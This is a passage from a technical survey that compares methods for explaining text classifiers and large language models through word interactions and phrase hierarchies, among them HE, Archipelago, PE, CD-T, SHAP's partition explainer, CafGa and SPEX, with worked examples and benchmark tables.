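A^{-g_j}(g_i) &= v(N \setminus g_j) - v(N \setminus (g_i \cup g_j)),
\end{aligned}
$$

and the difference between the two lines is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus g_i) - v(N \setminus g_j) + v(N \setminus (g_i \cup g_j)).$$

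Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves this expression unchanged, so HE's score is twice the expression's absolute value. HE with occlusion keeps all the other words in place, unlike HEDGE, the density ratio and SOC.

HE uses the probability of the predicted class, but the logits for "not very good" show how the choice works:

| Pair | Interaction with the third word present | HE score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 − 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = −4.0 | 8.0 |
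| "not" and "very" | −1.5 − 3.0 + 1.5 + 2.0 = −1.0 | 2.0 |
| "very" and "good" | −1.5 + 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.6 |

HE merges "not" with "good" and adds "very" afterwards. The density ratio merged "not very" first.

Because HE takes absolute values, it can also group words that duplicate each other, which HEDGE tends to separate. Suppose a review has a 0.98 probability of being positive. Removing either "great" or "wonderful" lowers this to 0.96, and removing both lowers it to 0.38. Occlusion gives each word only 0.02. The interaction is 0.98 − 0.96 − 0.96 + 0.38 = −0.56, so HE is likely to merge the two words early and give the group a score of 0.60. But with three such words, removing any two might barely change the probability. Every pair would then have an interaction near zero, and HE could miss the group.

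HE with occlusion displays occlusion scores, so readers who calculate an interaction from them have to reverse its sign, as in the "not good" example.

A single interaction score also can't show whether "not" changes the effect of "good" or the reverse, since both calculations give the same number. *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) proposes a directed graph, in which the link from "not" to "good" can differ from the link from "good" to "not".

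Ju and colleagues estimate that, with occlusion, the method runs the classifier about $3n^2$ times for a sentence of $n$ words, or half that if the program stores earlier outputs. Storing every output reduces this further, to 344 runs for a 19-word sentence, which is far fewer than HEDGE can need.

The LIME-based version reuses one set of 2,000 altered copies of the text. To remove a group, it refits the linear model on the copies that don't contain that group, which leaves about half of them. Ju and colleagues avoided drawing new copies because LIME's scores vary from one draw to the next, and this variation would look like interaction. They also limited this version to ten layers to save computation.

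### Results on SST and MNLI

Ju and colleagues tested HE on BERT models with 91.7% accuracy on SST and 83.9% on MNLI. They measured AOPC after deleting the top 10% and 20% of words, and again after replacing those words with padding. The table shows the average of these four results for each dataset, using the figures published in 2023.

| Method | SST | MNLI | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE with LIME | 0.526 | 0.843 | 0.685 |
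| HE with occlusion | 0.505 | 0.766 | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.480 | 0.771 | 0.625 |
| HEDGE | 0.398 | 0.696 | 0.547 |
| Occlusion | 0.387 | 0.663 | 0.525 |
| ACD | 0.351 | 0.606 | 0.479 |

Both variants of HE improved on the word scores they started from and did much better than the two methods that follow the adjacency rule. In the paper's 2022 preprint, HE also did better than LIME, averaging 0.628 to LIME's 0.562. But in the published version, LIME averages 0.625, almost the same as occlusion-based HE, and scores slightly higher than it on MNLI, the dataset where distant pairs should matter most.

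HE with LIME kept a clear lead of 0.060. But its scores from different layers are not comparable, so Ju and colleagues evaluated each layer separately and used the best result. To be fair, they also used the best of ten runs for plain LIME. Ten layers probably differ from one another more than ten runs of the same method do, so choosing the best may still have helped HE more.

AOPC also suits HE with occlusion unusually well, because HE with occlusion scores a group by how much the probability falls when the group is removed, and AOPC measures this same fall. The evaluation removes groups in order of score, starting with the highest and skipping any that would exceed the permitted number of words. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that AOPC tends to favour methods based on erasing words.

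### What random merging reveals

The ablation compares trees that use the same occlusion scores and differ only in how they merge groups. One version merges groups at random, another merges the neighbours with the strongest interaction, and the third is HE itself. HE did best on both datasets, and the version limited to neighbours came second. This is the most direct evidence against the adjacency rule, because only the merging method changes. In a 19-word sentence, HE has 171 possible first merges, compared with 18 when only neighbours can merge. The result shows that some of the extra pairs help find influential words.

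Random merging did slightly better than plain occlusion on SST but made almost no difference on MNLI. Ju and colleagues suggest that random groups are more likely to contain a meaningful combination when the text is short. The arithmetic supports this, since the chance that random merging puts two particular words in a group of their own is $2/(3(n-1))$ for a text of $n$ words, or 3.7% for 19 words and 1.8% for 38.

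That explains why the effect depends on length, but not why a random tree helps at all. A tree adds $n - 1$ group scores to the $n$ word scores, and the evaluation picks from the top of the combined list. If a random merge joins "great" with "wonderful", the group's high score puts it near the top, while useless groups mostly stay lower. Part of any tree's advantage over word scores may therefore come from having more scores to choose from. A random tree is a better baseline than plain occlusion for testing whether a merging rule works, but the earlier comparisons of ACD and HEDGE on AOPC did not include one.

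### Archipelago: separate sets instead of a tree

Tsang and colleagues had already dropped both the tree and the rule that grouped words must be adjacent in their 2020 framework, Archipelago. It divides a text into non-overlapping sets of words. ArchDetect finds the sets, and ArchAttribute scores each one with all the other words replaced by blanks.

ArchDetect computes the four-term interaction for every pair of words twice, once with all the other words present and once with blanks in their place. It squares both results and averages them. It then keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a word. For "not very good", the scores are as follows:

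| Pair | Third word present | Third word blank | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | −4.0 | −3.0 | 12.5 |
| "not" and "very" | −1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "very" and "good" | −0.3 | +0.7 | 0.29 |

The user decides how many pairs to keep. With one pair, the sets are "not … good", with a score of −1.5, and "very", with a score of 0.3. These add up to −1.2 rather than the classifier's output of −1.5, because the weaker interactions are missing. With two pairs, all three words end up in one set, whose score matches the output but doesn't show which words combined. Completeness therefore depends on keeping every interaction, but Tsang and colleagues use only the top three pairs in their text examples. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a method for image classifiers and compares it with Archipelago, fixes the number of sets at five.

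ArchDetect checks only two contexts, so it needs only 382 runs for 19 words. On four artificial functions with known interactions, it ranked the pairs perfectly, while the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance on three of them. Tsang and colleagues had chosen those three functions to suit the two contexts, so this mostly confirms that ArchDetect works as designed. In a more informative test on BERT and SST, adding the blank context changed many of the top pairs, but adding further random contexts changed few.

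Archipelago finds groups and scores them in separate steps because the interaction between words can have the opposite sign from their joint effect. This also applies to trees. In "bad terrible awful horrible movie", "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction because the second word adds less negative sentiment than it would alone. Colouring the pair by its interaction would therefore show it as positive. ArchAttribute instead scores the pair by its joint effect, which is negative.

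One published example is a long-distance interaction between "lousy" and "un" in "A lousy movie that's not merely unwatchable, but also unlistenable". The "un" is one of BERT's word pieces, not a whole word. Tsang and colleagues present this as a meaningful use of wide context, but two negative cues in one review may also interact simply because they are redundant.

### PE: a faster hierarchy

Chen and colleagues designed the Poincaré method (PE) to be faster than HE at building trees that group non-adjacent words. They start from BERT's word vectors and train two projections into hyperbolic space, where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. One projection places texts close to a point that represents their class. The other, trained on a collection of parsed sentences, makes a word's distance from the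 centre match its depth in the grammatical tree.

PE then gives each pair of words a cost:

$$e_{ij} = -\tilde\phi(i,j) + \alpha_1 d_{\text{class}}(i,j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_2\,(\text{depth}_i + \text{depth}_j).$$

Here $\tilde\phi(i,j)$ is the joint contribution of the two words, $d_{\text{class}}$ is their distance in the first projection, and the depths come from the second. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are between 0 and 1. PE sorts the pairs by the formula's value and merges those with the lowest values first. This is similar to building a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects a set of points with the smallest total edge weight.

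Chen and colleagues describe the contribution of $x_j$ as an estimate of the Shapley value, but they compute it by occlusion, as $f(X) - f(X \setminus x_j)$. They justify this partly by noting that attention has no built-in word order. The orders in the Shapley value, however, are those in which words are added to the input, so they determine which words are present, not their positions in the sentence. In "not good", occlusion and the Shapley value give "good" opposite signs.

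The cost also doesn't isolate interactions. Two words can merge early because each has a large effect by itself, as in ACD, or because they are high in the grammatical tree. For example, BERT classified the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?" from TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by the type of answer they need. PE grouped "center", "temperature", "the" and "earth" when $\alpha_2$ was 0.5, but replaced "center" with another "the" when $\alpha_2$ was 0. The first group is easier to understand, but the improvement came from grammar, and the classifier's output for these words was the same in both cases.

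PE is much faster than both HE and HEDGE. On Yelp reviews, it takes an average of 2.2 seconds per tree, compared with 16.2 for HE with occlusion and 20.4 for HE with LIME. However, PE requires training the projections once, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes the method less general.

They also report much higher AOPC values. These are for BERT after deleting the top 20% of words:

| Method | Rotten Tomatoes | TREC | Yelp |
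|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 0.352 | 0.220 | 0.138 |
| HE with LIME | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.075 |
| HE with occlusion | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.071 |

This comparison provides little evidence about PE's trees, because the evaluation ranks single words by their occlusion score minus their distances in the two projections. In the ablation, removing the occlusion score hurt the results most. Plain occlusion is therefore the obvious baseline, but it is missing from the main results. HE's low scores are also hard to explain, because HE with occlusion scored 0.563 in its own paper on SST, which has the same source.

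### Reading a group with gaps

Nested groups still form a tree when their words are not adjacent, but drawing that tree above a sentence in reading order would make its branches cross. Ju and colleagues use a grid with the single words in the bottom row. Each row above shows only the group formed at that step and its score. In the buffet example, the second row shows "Buffet" from one sentence joined with "buffet" from the other, and the fourth shows "available, has, a". To see how a group formed, the reader has to search the lower rows for its parts. A complete grid for a 19-word sentence has 19 rows. Archipelago's display is simpler, using colours for the scores and arrows to connect the words, but it shows only a few sets and omits the grouping steps.

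The groups can also be hard to interpret. For a review praising "lovingly dished out humor", PE first joins "out" with "humor" and later adds "delightful" from earlier in the sentence. "Out" only makes sense with "dished", which isn't in the group. Readers have to find "delightful, out, humor" in the sentence before they can compare its meaning with its score, which they don't have to do for a phrase like "a breath of fresh air".

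Ray Choudhury and colleagues also object to groups of arbitrary words, and propose linking phrases that are not next to each other. Each phrase stays readable, and a link can join a phrase in one input text to a phrase in the other. Their algorithm takes the attention weights between the two texts from one part of BERT's top layer, finds clusters of strongly connected words, and joins neighbouring words in each cluster into phrases. The method had modest success. Keeping only the top three pairs of phrases preserved the classifier's accuracy better than keeping random pairs, but removing them lowered the predicted probability less than removing random pairs did. The phrases also sometimes start or end in the wrong place.

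None of the papers on HE, Archipelago and PE tests how well people can use the explanations. Ju and colleagues explain that a reliable study would have to be very large, so they instead published displays for all 3,742 of their examples. They describe the displays as easy to read but did not measure this. Tsang and colleagues compared their scores with SST's human ratings, which cover only runs of adjacent words and so can't be used to check a set such as "lousy … un". The studies with people for ACD and HEDGE also used only adjacent words. HE's advantage over the adjacency rule has therefore been measured only by its effect on the classifier, and whether grouping non-adjacent words makes explanations harder to follow is unknown.

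## Contextual decomposition in transformers and explanations of large language models

HE and Archipelago find interactions by masking words and running BERT again. Contextual decomposition instead follows a phrase's contribution through the network, but two transformer operations mix the words in ways that are hard to undo. SCD, the sampling version of contextual decomposition, mostly did not decompose those operations. In 2024, Hsu and colleagues published CD-T, a set of decomposition rules for transformers.

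### Where a transformer mixes its words

An attention head computes three vectors for each position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values at all positions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector.

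Suppose every position's vector is already split into a phrase part $\beta$ and a context part $\gamma$. Queries and keys then split in the same way, and each product $q_i \cdot k_j$ expands into four terms: phrase with phrase, phrase with context, context with phrase, and context with context. An LSTM's memory update also produces terms that mix phrase and context, but attention adds two complications. First, the softmax divides each exponentiated score by their sum over all positions, so every weight depends on every word. Second, the head multiplies each weight by a value vector that also has a phrase part and a context part.

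Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. After the first attention layer, each vector contains contributions from the whole text, so the standard deviation depends on every word. For example, if the phrase contributes (2, 0) to a two-entry vector and the context contributes (1, −1), the total is (3, −1). Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2, so the output is (1, −1). The simplest way to split this output between the phrase and the context is to subtract each part's own mean and divide both parts by the standard deviation of the total, which gives (0.5, −0.5) to each. If the context contributed (3, −3) instead, the standard deviation would be 4 and the phrase's part would shrink to (0.25, −0.25), even though its input was still (2, 0).

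### What CD-T credits to the phrase

To score a phrase, CD-T puts the vectors of the phrase's words into $\beta$ and the vectors of all other words into $\gamma$. It then carries both parts through the network, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary run.

Linear layers follow the earlier versions of contextual decomposition. For nonlinear functions, CD-T returns to averaging over orders, which ACD had dropped. With the ReLU as the example, the phrase's share is

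$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(\beta) + \text{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \text{ReLU}(\gamma)\big].$$

In the earlier example with $\beta = -1$ and $\gamma = 3$, the phrase therefore gets −0.5 instead of ACD's 0, so "not" can again get credit for suppressing a unit that "good" activates.

In the attention heads, CD-T splits the values and leaves the weights whole:

$$\beta_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \gamma^v_j.$$

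The phrase gets credit for the content that the head copies from it, but not for its influence on where the head attends. Hsu and colleagues note that their framework could split the attention weights too. They chose the simpler rule because it was easier to program and its results seemed reliable, but they don't report a comparison.

A hypothetical attention head illustrates what this rule leaves out. The marker at the front of the text attends to itself, "not" and "good" with weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. In one dimension, the value vectors are 0 for the marker, −1.0 for "not" and 2.0 for "good". A filler with a value of 0 replaces any missing word and receives as much attention as the marker.

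| Words present | Weight on "not" | Weight on "good" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | – | – | 0 |
| "not" | 0.75 | – | −0.75 |
| "good" | – | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| both | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

The interaction is 0 + 0.75 − 1.20 + 0 = −0.45, mostly because "not" draws attention away from "good". CD-T gives −0.6 to "not", +0.6 to "good" and 0 to "not good", so the interaction under CD-T is zero. In any head, once the attention weights are fixed, the output is a sum over positions, so attention itself cannot add an interaction. Any interaction in a CD-T score has to come from the other operations, chiefly the nonlinear functions between attention layers. If BERT handles some negations by redirecting attention, the effect appears in CD-T as a lower score for "good".

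Hsu and colleagues treat self-attention as the only operation that earlier work had not covered, and they give no rule for layer normalisation. Keeping the divisor whole, as in the example above, would be consistent with how they treat attention weights, and would also make a phrase's score depend on its context.

A safeguard in the later version could also matter for negation. When the phrase and the context contribute with opposite signs, the two parts can grow very large while their sum stays small. To prevent this, the later version may set one part to zero and give the whole sum to the other. If the phrase part is 3 and the context part is −1, the phrase part would become either 2 or 0. This keeps the numbers stable, but it removes the opposite signs one would expect when "not" works against "good".

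### Contrasting phrases and a study with word scores

The first version of the paper tests CD-T's word and phrase scores on two fine-tuned BERT models. One classifies the two-class version of SST, with 92.4% accuracy. The other sorts articles from the AG News dataset into world, sports, business, and science and technology, with 95.1% accuracy.

For SST, Hsu and colleagues scored phrases in every validation sentence and listed the highest-scoring ones of several lengths:

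| Words | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "fun" | "awful" |
| 3 | "a beautiful madness" | "but lead nowhere" |
| 5 | "a deep and meaningful film" | "feels too formulaic and" |
| 8 | "binoche makes it interesting trying to find" | "to make a lifeless movie about the most" |

All the listed phrases have the sentiment that their scores imply, and the AG News phrases fit their topics. For example, "proprietary software blueprints used by cisco systems" is part of a top phrase for science and technology. As with ACD's lists, a single word such as "meaningful" or "lifeless" would explain most of these scores. "But lead nowhere" is better evidence that CD-T captures how words combine, but there are no scores for its separate words to compare it with. The paper also doesn't correlate CD-T's scores with SST's human phrase ratings, so CD-T can't be compared with SOC and SCD on that measure.

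Eleven graduate students with a research background in machine learning then compared CD-T with LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. As in the ACD study, they had to choose the better of two models (three questions for each combination of method and dataset) and rank the four explanations by how much they trusted them (five examples from each dataset).

On both datasets, the students identified the better model more often with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, which did about as well as guessing or slightly worse. Integrated gradients matched CD-T on SST and beat it on AG News. On trust, CD-T had an average rank of 2.1, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5, and integrated gradients came close.

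These results concern CD-T's word scores. The students saw sentences with single words shaded in blue, darker for a larger contribution, and no phrases or trees. Because the shading used one colour, they had no clear way to tell words that supported the prediction from words that opposed it. Choosing between the models was also easier than in the ACD study. Randomly permuting 5% of the weights reduced the SST model's accuracy to 60.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while ACD's weaker model reached 79.8%. On AG News, permuting 10% of the weights reduced accuracy to 66.7%.

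In the first version of the paper, Hsu and colleagues also used CD-T to trace the influential attention heads of a third BERT model, trained on pathology reports. The published version focuses on this kind of tracing, with tests on GPT-2 and a small model trained partly on Python code.

### From one classifier to a large language model

A large language model produces text, so an explanation method first has to turn the model's answer into a number. If the method has access to the model's probabilities, it can mask part of the prompt and measure how likely the original answer still is. For a yes-or-no question, it can subtract the log probability of "no" from that of "yes". If it has access only to the text, it can send the same question several times and count how often the answer is "yes".

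With such a number, HEDGE and HE would work on a large language model in principle, because they need only its outputs, but the number of model runs is the obstacle. For a 400-word prompt, HEDGE considers up to 79,800 cuts and could need 1.3 million runs, although many of them repeat. HE with occlusion needs about 160,000 runs even if it stores every output. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, likewise describe both methods as hard to scale to long inputs. One older tool avoids these runs by using a ready-made tree, and methods from 2025 and 2026 use larger units or no tree. None of the works describing these approaches reports testing a learned phrase tree on a large language model.

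### A tree supplied in advance: the partition explainer

SHAP, a software library for explanations based on Shapley values, includes a partition explainer that scores groups of words in a hierarchy. The user can supply the hierarchy, or the library's text masker builds a default one. A code comment quoted in a Chinese programming blog post, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, describes the default as a clustering that aligns with sentence structure. The function that builds it uses only the text's tokens, not the model, so two models that split a text into the same tokens get the same hierarchy.

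The scores are Owen values, a version of the Shapley value that averages only over the orders in which the words of each group stay together. For example, if "very good" is a group, "not" can come before or after both words but never between them.

The logits given earlier for "not very good" show how much the choice of tree matters:

| Grouping | "not" | "very" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups (Shapley values) | −2.33 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
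| "very good" together | −2.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "not very" together | −2.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Each row sums to the full output of −1.5, but changing the tree reduces the score for "good" by almost half, even with the same classifier. In a purely additive model, the grouping would not affect the scores.

Restricting the orders saves computation because, while the explainer divides credit within one group, each neighbouring group is either wholly present or wholly absent. In a balanced tree, the number of model runs therefore grows with the square of the number of words instead of exponentially. A 512-word text still needs roughly 260,000 runs, so users normally set a limit. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a notebook from the library's documentation, explains that under a limit the algorithm often assigns credit to a whole chunk of text without dividing it further. A highlighted phrase is therefore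 not evidence that the model treats those words as a unit, because the computation may have stopped there.

Even without a limit, the tree that the partition explainer uses to divide credit cannot show an interaction, because a group's Owen value is always the sum of its words' values. In the second row, "very good" scores 1.0, which is exactly 0.4 + 0.6. Subtracting the parts' scores from the whole's reveals an interaction in ACD's or HEDGE's trees, but here it gives zero at every join.

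### Words, phrases or sentences as units

CafGa lets the user group the text and doesn't build a tree. The user starts with words, sentences or paragraphs as units and can mark any phrase as a unit, as long as the units don't overlap. CafGa then removes many combinations of units, asks the model for ten responses to each altered prompt, and calculates the share that satisfy a rule such as "contains 'no'". It uses these shares to estimate a Shapley value for each unit.

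In one example, GPT-4o mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. It correctly advises against it. When the units are whole sentences, the two relevant sentences score highest. Treating the phrases "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" as separate units then raises the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the user has confirmed the model's reasoning.

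The scores don't fully support that conclusion. Part of the rise comes from the measure, which tracks how quickly the answer changes as a growing percentage of the words is removed. When the units around the key words are small, the test can remove those words without also deleting the rest of the sentence. High scores for both facts also don't show that the model combined them. Showing that would require calculating the interaction between the units, which CafGa doesn't do.

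In the user study, ten people, six with machine learning experience, made explanations with CafGa. Four other people, all machine learning specialists, then picked the most helpful of three explanations for each of ten examples. They chose the CafGa explanation 64% of the time, the one from a method called MExGen 28% and the one from the partition explainer 8%. On Yelp reviews, they chose CafGa 67% of the time, MExGen 33% and the partition explainer 0%.

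MExGen works on a fixed set of levels. It scores large units such as paragraphs, then divides only the highest-scoring one into smaller units. This needs far fewer runs than a full tree, but Boyle and colleagues point out that it can miss important words in units it never divides.

The study's percentages are rough because they are based on at most 40 choices. The lead over the partition explainer is still too large to dismiss, and Boyle and colleagues attribute it to automatic groupings that don't follow the meaning of the text. The specialists judged helpfulness, so a grouping that matched their own reading of the text had an advantage, whether or not it reflected how the model processed the text.

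Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use whole sentences and no tree. Their method links sentences in a prompt to a chosen sentence in the model's response, in two stages:

1. Collect prompts and responses from the language model, and train a smaller network to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones.
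2. Train another network to select the prompt sentences that the smaller network rates as compatible with the chosen response sentence, while leaving out as many others as possible.

After training, an explanation takes one pass through the selecting network and no further queries to the language model. However, the trained networks learn which sentences tend to go together, so they can select a sentence that fits a response well but did not influence it. An optional training step reduces this risk by having the language model respond to shortened prompts. Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational, not causal. Because the smallest unit is a sentence, the method cannot isolate the effect of a phrase within one, such as "not good".

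### Sparse interactions without a tree

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) keeps words as units and looks directly for interactions between them, wherever they are in the text. In its example, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative. Word-scoring methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX reports them as a pair. The LSTM in HEDGE's example misclassified a review with the same construction.

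SPEX writes the model's output $f(S)$, with only the words in $S$ present, as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group of words $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

With the logits from the two-word example, the coefficients for "not good" are 1.0 for "not", −0.25 for "good" and −0.75 for the pair. Multiplying the pair's coefficient by 4 gives the interaction of −3.0.

SPEX assumes that nearly all of the $2^{400}$ coefficients for a 400-word text are close to zero. It chooses its masks so that each large coefficient leaves a recognisable pattern of signs in the outputs. A decoding algorithm, of the kind used to correct errors in transmitted data, then identifies the group of words that produced each pattern. With the standard settings, this takes 35,328 runs for a text of 216 to 466 words. SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

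The sentiment test used 152 reviews from the IMDB collection and eight from SST, with 20 reviews in each of eight length groups. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so these results don't describe a large language model. Kang and colleagues masked random words and measured what share of the variation in the output each explanation could predict:

| Words in review | SPEX | All pairs of words | LIME (single words) |
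|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | – | 0.63 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.73 | – | 0.61 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |

The column for pairs comes from an index that fits every pair of words, which is too slow for long texts. In the shortest reviews, single words predict 83% of the variation, and adding pairs brings this to 96%. So interactions matter in short reviews, but most of what they add comes from pairs, the simplest kind. However, the test masks about half of the words at a time, so its results reflect DistilBERT's behaviour on badly damaged reviews as much as on intact ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that such scores are meaningful only relative to how a method defines an absent feature, and that researchers should report that definition.

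Scores for individual units did much worse when the large language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA, where an answer may require facts from several sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences as units, LIME predicted 38% of the variation and SPEX predicted 87%. On this kind of task, scores for individual units therefore miss most of how the model uses its input.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study GPT-4o mini's answers to a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". These words recall the original puzzle, in which the trolley heads towards the people, and Kang and colleagues suggest the model may be overfitted to it. The four words are scattered through the prompt, so a tree that follows the adjacency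 rule could not isolate them.

### Nested interactions

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold by using the fact that when SPEX finds a large coefficient for a group of words, the smaller groups inside it usually have large coefficients too. In 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words, again with DistilBERT, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

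To use this pattern, ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked copies of the text, trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the coefficients from those trees. A decision tree predicts an output by checking whether particular words are present. It differs from an explanation tree, which ProxySPEX doesn't build. On the film reviews, an explanation with about 200 coefficients was as accurate as one with the full set.

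The nesting is encouraging for methods such as ACD that grow a phrase one word at a time. For nearly all of the large groups, Butler and colleagues could find an order of adding words in which every step, from one word up to the full group, also had a large coefficient. The 80% figure is less impressive, though, because it includes single words. Removing the only word leaves the empty group, so a single word scores 100% whenever the constant term is among the largest coefficients. If half of the coefficients belonged to single words that scored 100%, the larger groups would need to average only 60% for the overall figure to reach 80%.

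Nested groups also don't have to form a tree. In "not good or funny", for example, "not" may interact strongly with both "good" and "funny". ProxySPEX can report both pairs, but a binary tree can include only one of them. The sparse methods avoid that choice, but they produce a list of about 200 overlapping groups, which Butler and colleagues acknowledge is harder to read than a list of word scores.

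## How the grouping rule changes the tree

A binary tree leaves out most of the groups that a text contains, and each method has its own rule for choosing which ones to keep. Published trees make it hard to see the effect of these rules, because the methods also score phrases differently and often explain different networks. A small invented classifier avoids this problem, because every rule can work from the same eight logits for "not very good":

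| Words present | Logit for "positive" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0.1 |
| "good" | 2.0 |
| "not very" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |
| "very good" | 3.0 |
| "not very good" | −1.0 |

These values differ slightly from the earlier ones for the same phrase. The logit for "negative" is always the same number with the opposite sign, so the classifier labels the full phrase negative. For each pair of words, the Shapley interaction index is the average of the interaction without the third word and the interaction with it:

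| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very" and "good" | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| "not" and "very" | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| "not" and "good" | −3.0 | −3.4 | −3.2 |

All the signs flip when the explanation is for "negative".

### One classifier, three trees

Three words have only three possible binary trees, one for each pair that can form the first group. The rules produce all three:

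| Rule | Group when explaining "positive" | Group when explaining "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Merge neighbours, absolute interaction | "very good" | "very good" |
| Merge neighbours, density ratio | "very good" | "very good" |
| Merge neighbours, signed interaction | "very good" | "not very" |
| Split, signed interaction (HEDGE) | "very good" | "not very" |
| Grow phrases word by word (ACD) | "very good" | "not very" |
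| Split, absolute interaction | "not very" | "not very" |
| Merge any pair, absolute interaction | "not … good" | "not … good" |

Merging neighbours by absolute interaction compares 0.7 with 0.3 and joins "very good". The density ratio makes the same choice:

$$r(\text{very}, \text{good}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 + 0.37 + 0.82} = 0.32, \qquad r(\text{not}, \text{very}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 + 2.18 + 0.37} = 0.08.$$

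The denominators use Shapley values from the game with all three words, an approximation that Zhang and colleagues give with their formula. Removing each word's partner first, as in the earlier calculation, would raise the first ratio to 0.45 and leave the second at 0.08.

Without the adjacency rule, "not" and "good" merge first because 3.2 is by far the largest absolute value. HE with occlusion keeps the third word in place, so it uses the middle column of the interaction table. It doubles the absolute values, which gives "not" and "good" a score of 6.8 and both other pairs 1.0. If HE could merge only neighbours, "very good" and "not very" would tie. With the third word masked, the same comparison would be 0.9 against 0.1. How a method treats the surrounding words can therefore affect the tree as well as the scores.

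Small changes to the classifier can also alter the tree. With the earlier logits for this phrase, the density ratio and the absolute interaction both joined "not very" first. No logit has changed by more than 0.5 since then, and the classifier still treats "not" as reversing "good".

### The class can decide the tree

When the explanation is for "positive", merging the neighbours with the highest signed interaction joins "very good" (+0.7) rather than "not very" (−0.3). For "negative", the signs flip to −0.7 and +0.3, so the same rule joins "not very".

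HEDGE uses the signed index to split the phrase. When it explains "negative", the two possible cuts have these values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{not / very good:} \quad & 1.0 - 0.5 + 3.0 = 3.5 \\
\text{not very / good:} \quad & 1.0 - 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5
\end{aligned}
$$

It makes the cut with the lower value and separates "good" from "not very". For "positive", the values are −3.5 and −2.5, so it cuts after "not" and keeps "very good" together. This example uses logits, but HEDGE uses the predicted class's probability. With probabilities, the values for the two cuts are 0.65 and 0.63, so HEDGE would make the same choice by a much smaller margin.

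ACD's tree also depends on the class. The table shows its algorithm as printed, with the logits as phrase scores and the priority of each selection in brackets. The queue is so short that the threshold of 90 selects one entry at a time.

| Step | Explaining "positive" | Explaining "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "good" (2.0) | "not" (0.5) |
| 2 | "very good" (3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0) | "not very" (0.5 − 0.5 = 0) |
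| 3 | "very" (0.1) | "not very good" (1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5) |
| 4 | "not" (−0.5) | |

In the "positive" column, the algorithm stops after step 4 because it has selected every word, and the whole phrase goes on top. The pseudocode's loop, however, runs until the queue is empty. It would next take "not very" from the queue, with a priority of 0, but that phrase overlaps with "very good", and overlapping phrases cannot belong to the same tree.

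Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchies are class-specific, and in their robustness test they averaged the results for the original and altered predictions. But their introductory figure shows a tree for a network's classification of "not very good" as negative, and that tree groups "very good" first. With the logits used here, the printed algorithm produces that tree only when the class being explained is "positive". Ranking by absolute priority would produce it for both classes.

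The rules based on absolute values give the same tree for both classes because the two logits are exact opposites. A classifier with three or more classes has no such symmetry, so even these rules could give a different tree for each class.

In an appendix to their 2022 preprint, Ju and colleagues argue that a signed rule wrongly ignores interactions in which two groups reduce each other's scores. In this example, "not" and "good" have an index of −3.2 when the explanation is for "positive". Even if a signed rule could merge any pair, it would join "very good" first and leave the strongest interaction for the top of the tree.

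### Splitting and merging can disagree

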